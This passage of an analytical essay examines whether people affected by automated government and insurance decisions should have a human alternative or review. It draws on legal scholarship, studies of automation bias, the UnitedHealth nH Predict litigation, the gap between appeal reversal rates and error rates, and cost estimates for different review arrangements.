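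A deeper problem with the claim that the software makes fewer errors is that some decisions have no purely factual right answer. How many hours of help a disabled person should get, unlike whether the software misread a code, is partly a judgement about what the state owes her. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle, and that relying on quantifiable data changes the nature of the decision. Huq partly agrees, and would not use machines for decisions with an ethical element or where there is no sound measure of what the software should predict.

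In the hypothetical, accuracy is a reason to offer a review that can consider new evidence, but not to let patients opt out of the automated decision, because a patient who chose a caseworker instead would raise her risk of a wrong award from 5 to 10 per cent.

### Dignity and being heard

People often value a hearing even when they expect to lose. The philosopher John Tasioulas explains why with a passage from Plato's *Laws* about two kinds of doctor. One questions his patients, explains the illness and treats them only with their consent. The other, who treats slaves, prescribes without listening or explaining and hurries to the next patient. Both might prescribe the same medicine, but only the first treats the patient as a partner.

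Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, applies this to judges. He argues that the rule of law exists chiefly to respect people's capacity to weigh reasons and choose for themselves. A judge who hears people's arguments and responds shares that capacity and recognises it in them. Software lacks the capacity, so this mutual recognition is missing even when the result is correct.

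Huq replies that being judged by a person can be humiliating. A welfare applicant may have to reveal her failings to a powerful stranger who ranks her in minutes and may dislike her. An impersonal process could spare her this. He notes that users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged. He suspects that the demand for a human is "little more than an aesthetic preference", and that the next generation may not find a machine's decision dehumanising. Mercy is discretionary, so people who want a human decision in the hope of mercy cannot claim that mercy as a right.

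The Woebot comparison is imperfect, because the chatbot does not decide whether its users get home care, but Huq is right that people differ. An applicant whom caseworkers have treated with contempt may prefer the software, while another may find it unbearable to plead with a web form. Dignity therefore favours letting each person choose, which makes it the best argument for an opt-out. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami, whom Tasioulas quotes, found that criminal offenders preferred a human judge even knowing that the judge might make more errors, though she herself would choose the algorithm.

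A better system weakens this argument but does not defeat it. An adult may reasonably accept a 10 per cent risk of error instead of 5 per cent in order to talk to a person, but she has a weaker claim to have taxpayers fund a less accurate service because she prefers it. Her claim is stronger if other people already get the human service. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for arrangements in which elites receive human attention and everyone else receives automation, as when social media companies reserve human review of posts for a select few. Someone left with the software may reasonably conclude that the institution values her less.

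An opt-out can also work against the people it is meant to protect. If an agency offers a decision in two days to those who give up human review and in two months to those who keep it, a patient who needs care now has little choice. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) argues that nobody should induce vulnerable people to surrender basic rights, even if they would be better off by a utilitarian calculation. On that view, a patient who chooses the automated route should keep her right to contest the result.

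### Someone to answer for the decision

Tasioulas's argument about accountability does not depend on how people feel. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The law should treat people as capable of understanding reasons and acting on them.
2. It does this fully only if whoever decides a case can commit to applying the law, judge that particular case and answer for the judgement.
3. Software cannot make such a commitment, because it cannot step back and consider whether it ought to follow the law.
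4. A decision by software therefore lacks something valuable, even when it is legally correct.

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh rejects the second premise. He would accept an AI judge if a panel of expert lawyers found its written opinions as persuasive as those of human judges, regardless of how it produced them. Tasioulas answers that a decision can match the law by coincidence. He cites an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the picture. Home-care software might assign a patient the right number of care hours because of her postcode, then the wrong number when she moves. An explanation written afterwards would not help if it cited her medical needs when her postcode had determined the result.

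Tasioulas distinguishes being accountable for a system from being accountable for a single decision. He accepts that someone is always accountable for an automated system, as its defenders can argue, because officials chose the software and engineers designed it. In the hypothetical, the agency's director could truthfully tell the patient that 95 per cent of awards are correct, but the patient would still not know why she was awarded eight hours.

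Huq objects that governments often act without giving reasons, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear a case. Huq adds that human minds are opaque too, and that designers build their reasons into software in advance, where officials cannot easily manipulate them later. But the designers' reasons only explain why the software takes account of strokes. They don't explain why it recorded this one wrongly. Courts do sometimes give no reasons, but that is a poor excuse for an agency that cuts someone's care, because the law already expects the agency to explain such a decision.

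The comparison is too favourable to human officials. Tasioulas is writing about appeal judges, who have time to hear arguments and explain their rulings. A caseworker with ten minutes for each file may offer nothing similar. He says that human judgement at least makes real answerability possible, but concedes that greater accuracy could outweigh it in some settings. Stern (2024), in *Commentary on John Tasioulas*, reports a strong belief in most jurisdictions that AI should not replace judicial decisions for now.

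Greater software accuracy weakens this argument less than any other for a specifically human role, because it does not depend on the software being inaccurate. Under this argument, an official must be able to answer for the particular decision. Naming an official on the letter is not enough, because nobody can honestly vouch for a figure they have not examined and cannot change. The stroke patient would therefore be entitled, on request, to a review by someone with the power to restore her hours, but the argument does not require an alternative process for everyone from the start.

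### The exception to a statistical rule

A rule can be accurate on average and still be unsuitable for a particular person. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) assumes that every data-driven rule fits some people badly, through no fault of theirs, and that nobody can reliably identify them in advance. It concludes that a decision-maker should not presume that the rule fits and, before inflicting serious harm, must take enough care to rule out that the person is an exception.

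How much care is enough depends on the harm the decision could do, individualisation (how much relevant information about the person the rule uses), and uncertainty. More information can reduce only some of that uncertainty. The patient's full medical notes would show how often she has fallen, but no record can establish whether she will fall next month. Adding detail can even make a prediction less certain. If software compares a patient with similar past patients, including her weight for every year of her life will leave very few people who resemble her.

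The right Cen and Raghavan propose concerns how a decision is made, not whether it is correct. If a judge sentenced people by tossing a coin, some sentences would be right, but the method would still wrong everyone sentenced. A careful decision can satisfy the right and still be mistaken. They find a precedent in *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), in which the Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences because such a severe punishment requires considering the individual offender and offence.

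People make generalisations too, but software repeats the same mistake wherever organisations use it. Suppose three employers use a program that wrongly rejects 5 per cent of qualified applicants. If it assesses each applicant the same way every time, all three will reject the same 50 qualified applicants in every thousand. If the employers instead use three recruiters who each wrongly reject 10 per cent, and the recruiters' mistakes are unrelated, all three will reject only one in a thousand, even though each recruiter makes twice as many mistakes as the program.

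This argument therefore also holds in the hypothetical, because a 95 per cent success rate does not show that the software suited the stroke patient. But it does not necessarily require a human. Cen and Raghavan apply the duty to "a machine or machine-aided human", so software that recognised an unusual case and asked for more evidence might fulfil it. They note that people readily take account of unexpected facts, whereas most data-driven rules accept only fixed inputs. They also want people to be able to contest a decision. A complainant would show that the decision-maker had neglected one of the three factors. The decision-maker could reply that doing better would take excessive resources or harm others, and the complainant could then propose a workable alternative.

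Huq sees less reason to object to statistical evidence, particularly for predictions, and points out that machines can use individual evidence too. But he identifies a problem when officials use statistics to establish what someone has already done. If a laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time, its owner can guess from another room that it is blue now, but would make the same guess if it were not. A friend looking at the screen would see its actual color. Similarly, even if most people with a certain pattern of wages have committed fraud, that does not show that a particular claimant did. Huq regards this mainly as the state's problem, because punishing people on such evidence will not deter fraud. An innocent claimant surely has a complaint of her own, since nothing she did or refrained from doing could have changed the evidence against her. But her complaint is about the evidence,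 so it would be equally strong against a human who relied on it.

### A right to a well-calibrated machine decision

Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, enforceable in court. At a minimum, the software must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's usual performance standards. It must also respect due process, privacy and equality, although he leaves the details for later work. The proposal covers decisions that governments make in large numbers and for which there are enough past data to make good predictions. Auditors would examine the code and test how the system behaves in use. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* welcomes this approach and suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may fade.

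Insisting on human judgement can lead to worse decisions. Huq cites Flint, Michigan, which in 2018 stopped using a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city returned to human judgement and found far fewer defective pipes.

An audit would also have served most people in the Michigan unemployment system better than a right of appeal. It could have exposed the wage averaging within months and helped even those who never opened their letters. But correcting the software would not have returned anyone's money. The agency had to reopen tens of thousands of individual cases to find out whom it owed.

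The case of the stroke patient shows the main weakness of Huq's alternative. The software in the hypothetical could pass every audit, so its decision would count as well calibrated, and she would still get only eight hours of care. Huq accepts this consequence, arguing that an error is not in itself a wrong. Criminal courts, after all, convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt, knowing that some of the people they convict will be innocent. But those people can appeal. Accepting that some unknown errors will occur is different from refusing to correct one that the patient can point to.

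She does not have to choose between the two rights. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes an individual right to contest decisions in addition to regulation of whole systems. It classifies possible designs by whether they set precise rules or broad standards, and whether they guarantee only a procedure or also substantive rights. A 30-day deadline for replying to an appeal would be a precise procedural rule, while a requirement that awards meet a patient's reasonable needs would be a broad substantive standard.

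Huq also argues that scattered individuals cannot use such rights to correct their imbalance of power with the state or a large company. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* answers this concern by proposing rights for groups to contest AI systems. For instance, a disability organisation could challenge the misread stroke code on behalf of every patient it affects, including those too ill to appeal.

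### AI as the reviewer

If review is valuable mainly because it corrects errors, the reviewer might be another AI system. Huq comes close to this view when he suggests that a second machine may give the best explanation of a complex algorithm's decision, since a human reviewer may understand little of how the algorithm works. Tasioulas replies that a separate system's explanation may have nothing to do with the real cause of the decision. This is a good objection to using a second system to explain decisions, but a weaker one to having it reconsider the case and replace the decision, because its own assessment would then determine the result.

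More capable AI makes the idea more plausible than it was when Huq wrote in 2020. Language models can read a patient's letter about her falls, ask her questions and compare her answers with the medical notes, so they are not confined to fixed inputs. This weakens the claim that only a human can notice what the data omit or recognise an exception. It also calls into question Huq's limits on automation, because they rest on what machines could do at the time rather than on principle.

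The second system would have to be independent of the first. If it reads the same faulty code, it will probably confirm the eight hours, and two systems trained on similar data may make the same mistakes even if different companies built them. The second system would also need access to the original records and to evidence from the patient, and the authority to overturn the first result. The first system could not safely choose cases for review by referring only those it rates as uncertain, because it may assign high confidence to a wrong answer when the stroke code is wrong.

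Tasioulas's argument about answerability would largely hold even if an AI reviewer were excellent. He applies it even to future generally intelligent systems if they merely pursue goals that others have set. A system that could question its goals and commit itself to the law would challenge his third premise more strongly, though a patient would still need some way to hold it responsible. Until then, an agency could let AI handle most reviews and let patients who remain dissatisfied go to an official who has the power to change the result.

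Greater machine capability is also a reason to keep people involved. Tasioulas warns that if machines take over legal judgement, humans will lose the practice they need to scrutinise the machines. A caseworker who has not assessed a patient in ten years may be unable to tell whether eight hours is too few, even if the system explains its answer clearly.

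## Do human reviewers correct the errors of automated systems?

Human reviewers correct some of automated systems' errors, but they also accept many wrong outputs and overrule many correct ones. Their success depends largely on whether they can see evidence that the system lacked or misread, and whether their employer lets them act on it. Most of the research is on officials or doctors who see the software's output before deciding, as in pre-decision sign-off. Appeals are harder to study because researchers usually see only the cases that people chose to contest.

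Governments have seldom based their review requirements on such research. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, bills, court rulings and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by software, fourteen stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement.

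Green objected that most evidence suggests people cannot do what these policies expect of them. Even officials with real discretion often follow bad advice from software or reject good advice. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. Green also argued that review creates a false sense of security. An agency may adopt faulty software because a person will check it, then blame that person when the check fails.

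### Judges who overrule a risk score

The most detailed study of experts overruling an algorithm comes from the bail courts of a large mid-Atlantic city, where judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. Each judge reads a report that recommends release or detention and scores, from 1 to 6, the defendant's risk of missing a court date and risk of a new arrest. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases that 62 judges handled between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overruled the recommendation in 18 per cent of cases, rejecting 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of the recommendations to detain.

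It is hard to tell which of these overrides were mistakes, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigns judges to cases almost at random, and some judges release nearly everyone. Their cases show roughly how often all defendants at a given level of risk would miss court or be arrested again if released. The researchers used these rates to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because a lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one even if both are equally good at judging defendants' risk.

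Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of 15 per cent. When they overruled the algorithm, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than it and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges did no better than if they had chosen at random.

The skilled judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the others, and did so for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups of judges seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the skilled judges gave more importance to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less skilled judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been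 arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

These judges generally made up their minds from the report before the hearing. Hearings usually lasted less than five minutes, and the judges typically asked the defendant no questions. The study is therefore strong evidence that most judges cannot improve on a risk score by reading a file, but it provides much less evidence about what happens when the person affected points out a specific mistake.

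### Screeners who saw the wrong score

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were better at resisting faulty output. They answer a hotline for reports of abuse and neglect and decide which calls the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that gave each case a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for the predicted risk of a child's removal from home was 18 or higher, the tool labelled the investigation mandatory, and a worker who wanted to close the case needed a supervisor's approval.

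A technical fault made some database queries wrongly return zeros, so the tool displayed some incorrect scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions in 11,802 referrals. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers chose to investigate almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher, and only around 30 per cent of the rest. If workers had simply followed the tool, cases with the same displayed score would have had the same chance of investigation.

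The investigators' findings when they visited the families support these choices. Among families with scores in the same range, the investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others. The workers were less successful with scores that were too high. Of all cases marked "mandatory", they sent 66 per cent for investigation, and they still sent 57 per cent of those the tool had marked by mistake.

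The researchers treated the score that the tool should have shown as the correct one, although that score was also only a prediction, and most of the errors were small. Still, unlike laboratory experiments, the study could observe trained staff making real decisions about children, and the staff did not know that anyone would later compare their choices with corrected scores.

The results probably differed from those in the bail courts because the errors were of a different kind. When the Allegheny tool missed a family's earlier contact with child services, a worker could find it in the county's records. The bail judges were trying to predict behaviour better than an algorithm that was working as designed. In the hypothetical home-care case, the misread stroke code resembles the Allegheny fault because the right information is in the patient's notes. A forecast of how much help she will need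 next year is closer to a bail decision, and a caseworker who overruled the forecast would be less likely to improve the result.

### When people add to a machine's accuracy

Experiments across many fields show a similar pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, the AI, and the two together performed. To compare tasks as different as diagnosing disease and spotting fake reviews, the paper used Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

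People with AI help did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

In one of these experiments, an AI system identified fake hotel reviews with 73 per cent accuracy and people with 55 per cent. Together they reached 69 per cent, which was worse than the AI alone. On pictures of birds, the AI was again 73 per cent accurate, but people reached 81 per cent, and the two together reached 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement over the AI's.

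This is a problem for policies that rely on human sign-off. A human check improves accuracy most where the software is worse than the staff, but that is also where an agency has the least reason to use the software. Where the software is better, giving staff the last word will add errors on average, though it can still prevent many errors in a small group of cases, such as those in which a patient has new evidence.

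Better AI does not remove the problem. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model improved physicians' diagnoses. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. Those who could consult the model had a median score of 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those with only conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Physicians therefore gained almost nothing from access to a model that outperformed them. This is the opposite of automation bias, since reviewers can also fail by trusting a machine too little.

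### Seeing the machine's answer first

A reviewer who sees an automated system's answer first may never form an independent view. Dratsch and colleagues tested this with 27 radiologists, who read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. Experience therefore gave only partial protection. A deployed system might make fewer mistakes than this simulated one, but radiologists who rarely saw mistakes might also be less alert to them.

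More recent experiments have found similar deference outside medicine. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose candidates for interview in 1,526 hiring scenarios. People had four minutes per scenario to read five résumés and pick three. The researchers matched the candidates' work histories for quality and used names and memberships to signal race. Without AI recommendations, people chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI's recommendations favoured one group, people favoured it too, up to 90 per cent of the time. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant were sometimes influenced by them.

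The candidates were similarly qualified, so participants who followed the AI were not passing over obviously better applicants. The experiment is therefore better evidence of whether people notice a biased pattern than of whether they notice a bad recommendation. A reviewer who signs off on decisions one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them, even when the software disadvantages a whole group.

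People also correct fewer errors when correcting them takes more work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to fix a wrong label if fixing it took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. An employee in a benefits office faces the same incentive if approving an award takes one click but changing it requires a page of written reasons.

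*Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that having reviewers commit to an answer before they see the machine's reduces over-reliance. It tries a version of this remedy on language models that check the findings of security software, since an AI reviewer may also defer to the output it is supposed to check. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts first judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25 per cent, then saw the AI's advice and could revise their answer. They switched to the AI's answer in 67 of 560 assessments, correcting a mistake of their own in 29 cases and abandoning a correct answer in 38.

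The experts mostly kept to their first judgement, but the AI's advice still did slightly more harm than good. The reported rate of automation bias was about 7 per cent (38 of 560 assessments). This rate isn't directly comparable with the mammogram results, because the 560 assessments include cases where the AI was right.

A stricter arrangement would hide the software's answer from the reviewer. Suppose software makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 wrong, and a caseworker who decides the same cases afresh gets 100 wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in only five cases. They will disagree in 140, and the software will be right in 95 of those. If the caseworker's answer replaces the software's, errors will double from 50 to 100. If a second official examines the 140 disagreements, that official can find all but five of the software's errors. In practice, some cases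 are hard for everyone, so more than five shared errors would remain. A fresh decision is therefore most useful for finding cases that need a closer look.

Not all studies find strong automation bias. A *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. All four had tested experts on tasks from their own work, whereas many of the nine had used online workers with no stake in the result. The bias was much weaker in the studies that did find it among experts doing realistic tasks. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial of a chatbot that prepares patients' information for a specialist, researchers could not distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not. This suggests that the physicians did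 not copy the chatbot's conclusions, but it does not show what they would have done if those conclusions had been wrong.

### Reviews that take seconds

Outside experiments, an organisation may give its reviewers no real chance to disagree. Cigna, a large American health insurer, is fighting a lawsuit over a system called PxDx. According to the complaint, as described in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), the system let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. If the allegation is true, doctors approved every denial too quickly to have read the patients' records.

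A lawsuit against UnitedHealth raises a different problem, that staff may have looked at the patient but had little freedom to depart from the software. The case concerns Medicare Advantage, under which private insurers provide Medicare, the federal health insurance mainly for people over 65. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth built an algorithm, nH Predict, that compares a new patient with about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient should need after leaving hospital.

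Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, then stopped. His family disagreed and paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died. His estate became the lead plaintiff in a proposed class action filed in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Potter also reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the algorithm's prediction (less than five hours on a predicted 20-day stay), and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

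The case against UnitedHealth has survived a major legal challenge. *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026) reports that a federal judge ordered the company in March 2026 to hand over documents about nH Predict. The suit was still pending in late September 2026, and a similar class action is under way against Humana, which also used the tool.

### Why a high reversal rate is not an error rate

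The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90 per cent error rate comes from the UnitedHealth complaint. The plaintiffs allege that about 90 per cent of the denials were overturned on appeal, but that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would have reconsidered the other 9,980.

Figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole show the same gap. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, analysed insurers' reports on requests for approval before treatment. Insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7 per cent. Only 11.5 per cent of those denials (roughly 470,000) were appealed, and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7 per cent of the appealed denials (roughly 380,000). About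 3.6 million denials were not appealed. The figures include all denials, whether or not software played a part.

People who are wrongly denied have more reason to appeal, so appealed denials are wrong more often than denials in general. Suppose an insurer issues 100,000 denials, of which 5,000 are wrong. If 40 per cent of the wrongly denied patients appeal, and 1 per cent of the rest, there will be 2,950 appeals, and 3,000 wrong denials will never reach a reviewer. A perfect reviewer would reverse 2,000 of the appealed denials, or 68 per cent, although only 5 per cent of all denials were wrong.

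An insurer that is wrong half the time could publish exactly the same figures if only 4 per cent of the patients with a wrong denial appealed, and 1.9 per cent of those with a right one:

| Out of 100,000 denials | 5 per cent wrong | 50 per cent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Appeals against wrong denials | 2,000 (40 per cent) | 2,000 (4 per cent) |
| Appeals against right denials | 950 (1 per cent) | 950 (1.9 per cent) |
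| Share of appeals that succeed | 68 per cent | 68 per cent |
| Wrong denials that nobody reviews | 3,000 | 48,000 |

In general, let *e* be the share of denials that are wrong, *a* the share of wrong denials that people appeal, and *b* the share of right denials that people appeal. A perfect reviewer will then reverse this share of appeals:

*ea* / (*ea* + (1 − *e*)*b*)

Insurers publish the overall appeal rate and the reversal rate, but these two figures are not enough to calculate the share of denials that were wrong. For Medicare Advantage in 2024, even if every appeal was decided correctly, that share could be anywhere from 9 per cent, if all the unappealed denials were right, to 98 per cent, if they were all wrong. Both extremes are implausible.

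A reversal does not always mean that the first decision was a mistake. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked necessary documents, which the patient's doctor then supplied on appeal. In that case the insurer may have been right to refuse the incomplete request, though the patient still had to wait.

To find the error rate, someone has to check denials that nobody appealed. In the example, a random sample of 1,000 unappealed denials would contain about 31 wrong ones if the insurer was wrong 5 per cent of the time, and about 495 if it was wrong half the time. Michigan's unemployment agency re-examined all its unappealed fraud findings, rather than a sample, and reversed 70 per cent.

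### Who does not appeal?

Public data show how many people appeal, but very little about who they are. Medicare Advantage insurers report totals for each government contract, which usually covers several plans, and do not break them down by type of service. Huq's prediction that wealth and knowledge of the system determine who appeals is plausible, but researchers cannot test it with these totals. The federal Medicare agency began a pilot in 2026 to collect more detailed figures and expected to extend it to all plans in 2027. KFF expects such data to help show whether insurers deny some patients' requests more often than others'.

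Differences between insurers suggest that patients' character does not fully explain whether they appeal. In 2024, patients appealed 1.6 per cent of denials at Kaiser, which generally runs its own hospitals, and 19.9 per cent at CVS Health. The share of appeals that succeeded ranged from 51 per cent at Kaiser to 95.5 per cent at Centene. Insurers may differ in how clearly they explain a denial and how easy they make it to respond, though they also cover different patients and treatments.

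Appeal rates also vary by treatment. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, patients and providers appealed 19.6 per cent of denials for certain ambulance journeys in 2022 and won 26.3 per cent of those appeals. For certain medical equipment, they appealed only 1.5 per cent of denials but won 63.9 per cent of those appeals. Perhaps people appealed equipment denials only when they had very strong cases, or perhaps more of those denials were wrong. In either case, a low appeal rate is poor evidence that people accept the decisions.

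Green argues that many people lack the means or knowledge to request a review, and that reviews can be too slow to prevent harm. He does not measure how often this happens, but his argument fits the known cases. Many of the people accused in Michigan never read the letters. The Lokken family knew about the decision and disagreed with it, but had to pay for Lokken's care in the meantime, which a poorer family could not have done.

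### What makes review more likely to work

Reviewers do best with evidence that does not come from the software. The Allegheny workers had the caller's account and the county's own records, so they could notice when a score didn't fit. The tool gave them no explanation of the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think an explanation might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged workers from opening the records. In the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues combined, explanations made no significant difference on average. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the output easy compared with doing the whole task. A caseworker can quickly check an explanation such as "no history of stroke" against a patient's notes, but would struggle to check a list of forty weighted factors.

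Reviewers need time for such checks. Among the pathology experts, time pressure made the errors from automation bias larger but not more frequent. Busy officials may also use a score to justify getting through their work. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of pretrial hearings, found that judges with heavy caseloads and limited resources cited risk scores selectively to support punitive decisions. But more time would not have helped the least skilled bail judges in the mid-Atlantic study if they had spent it on irrelevant facts.

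A reviewer's authority to overrule the software depends on more than formal permission. The Allegheny workers needed a supervisor's approval to close a case marked mandatory, yet about a third of those cases were not investigated. A reviewer who risks discipline for departing from the prediction, as naviHealth's staff reportedly did, is in a much weaker position. Fear of blame can have a similar effect without any formal rule. Albright studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in only some cases. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright argues that the recommendation made a mistake less damaging to the judge, who could point to the algorithm if the defendant reoffended. By the same reasoning, caseworkers who raise an award against the software's advice take a personal risk that they could avoid by following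 it.

The evidence for training is encouraging but limited. The Allegheny workers had learned to assess cases before the county introduced the tool, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether later recruits would do as well. In the hiring experiment, people who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status were up to 13 per cent more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that physicians may gain more from language models if they are trained to use AI. None of these findings shows that a short course on automation bias would enable a caseworker to catch a misread medical code.

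Feedback is the condition with the least direct evidence, although the case for it is strong. A judge who detains a defendant never learns whether that person would have come back to court. A caseworker who approves too few hours of care hears about it only if the patient complains, so appeals alone give reviewers a distorted picture of their mistakes. In experiments cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues, people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it repeat an error, but people who react this way may also start to ignore its good advice. Random checks of both approved and overruled decisions would give reviewers a fairer record. They would also provide evidence of whether reviewers can oversee the algorithm, which Green wants agencies to show before they adopt one.

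## What does human review cost, and can it be offered at scale?

Human review costs money because reviewers need time, training and access to the original records. Organisations often automate decisions to save this money. An agency can therefore object that to offer a human alternative, it would have to run a second, slower process alongside the software for a minority of applicants, and that the money would do more good if spent on benefits or faster decisions for everyone. How strong this objection is depends on which protection the agency has to provide.

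### The price of each protection

Suppose an agency's software makes a million decisions a year and refuses 10 per cent of applicants. If a human decision takes half an hour and staff time costs $60 an hour, each one costs $30.

If 12 per cent of the 100,000 refused applicants ask for a review, close to the rate for Medicare Advantage denials in 2024, staff will review 12,000 cases at a cost of $360,000. If the agency instead offers an opt-out and 5 per cent of all applicants take it, staff will decide 50,000 cases for $1.5 million. The opt-out costs about four times as much because most of the people who use it would have been approved by the software anyway (45,000 of them, if they resemble other applicants). If staff must sign off on every refusal, they will read 100,000 files at a cost of $3 million.

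These figures assume that the agency pays only for the minutes its reviewers spend on cases. In practice it also has to train them, supervise them and keep a telephone line and a records system running, whether or not anyone appeals. Suppose this adds $500,000 a year:

| Protection | Cases for staff | Staff hours | Cost of staff time | Total with fixed costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review on request (12 per cent of refusals) | 12,000 | 6,000 | $360,000 | $860,000 |
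| Opt-out (5 per cent of all applicants) | 50,000 | 25,000 | $1.5 million | $2 million |
| Sign-off on every adverse decision | 100,000 | 50,000 | $3 million | $3.5 million |

If a reviewer spends 1,500 hours a year on casework, the agency needs four reviewers for the first arrangement, 17 for the second and 34 for the third. A larger team would also need more supervisors, so the table probably understates the cost of the opt-out and the sign-off.

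Having staff decide all million cases would cost $30 million. If the software decided the cases and staff signed off on every refusal, the agency would save $26.5 million, minus the price of the software. Sign-off looks expensive compared with running the software, but it would cost much less than having staff decide every case.

### If AI makes appealing easy

Language models could quickly increase the number of appeals. A model can read a refusal letter, find the rule it cites and draft an appeal in minutes, so people who used to give up may now appeal. Suppose this raises the appeal rate from 12 to 40 per cent, and reviewers need 45 minutes for each appeal instead of 30 because the letters are longer. The cost of staff time would rise from $360,000 to $1.8 million, which is more than the cost of the opt-out.

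Some of that money would buy better results. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 refusals are wrong. Before the new tools, the 12,000 appeals included 2,400 of these, or one in five. Afterwards, the 40,000 appeals include 4,500, or about one in nine. Reviewers now see nearly twice as many of the wrong refusals, but each one costs $400 to reach instead of $150.

The agency can use AI too. If a program matched each claim in the letter to the relevant page of the file and cut each review to 15 minutes, reviewing the 40,000 appeals would cost $600,000. A tool that only finds evidence is safer than one that recommends an outcome, because people tend to follow a recommendation they see first.

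### When is a review worth its cost?

A review pays for itself when the loss it can be expected to avoid, by reversing wrong decisions, is greater than the harm from reversing right ones plus the cost of the review. In symbols, let *p* be the share of reviewed decisions that are wrong. Let *r* be the chance that a reviewer reverses a wrong decision, and *f* the chance that a reviewer reverses a right one. Let *L* be the loss if a wrong decision stands, *W* the loss from reversing a right one, and *c* the cost of a review. The review pays when:

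*prL* > (1 − *p*)*fW* + *c*

One in five of the 12,000 appeals concerns a wrong refusal. If reviewers decide nine in ten cases correctly, and a wrong refusal or a wrong approval costs $1,000, the average review avoids a loss of $180, causes a loss of $80 and costs $30 in staff time. The net gain is $70 per review, or $840,000 over 12,000 reviews, which is enough to cover the fixed costs. With only 1,600 appeals and the same share of wrong refusals, the gain would be $112,000, and the agency would lose money by maintaining the service.

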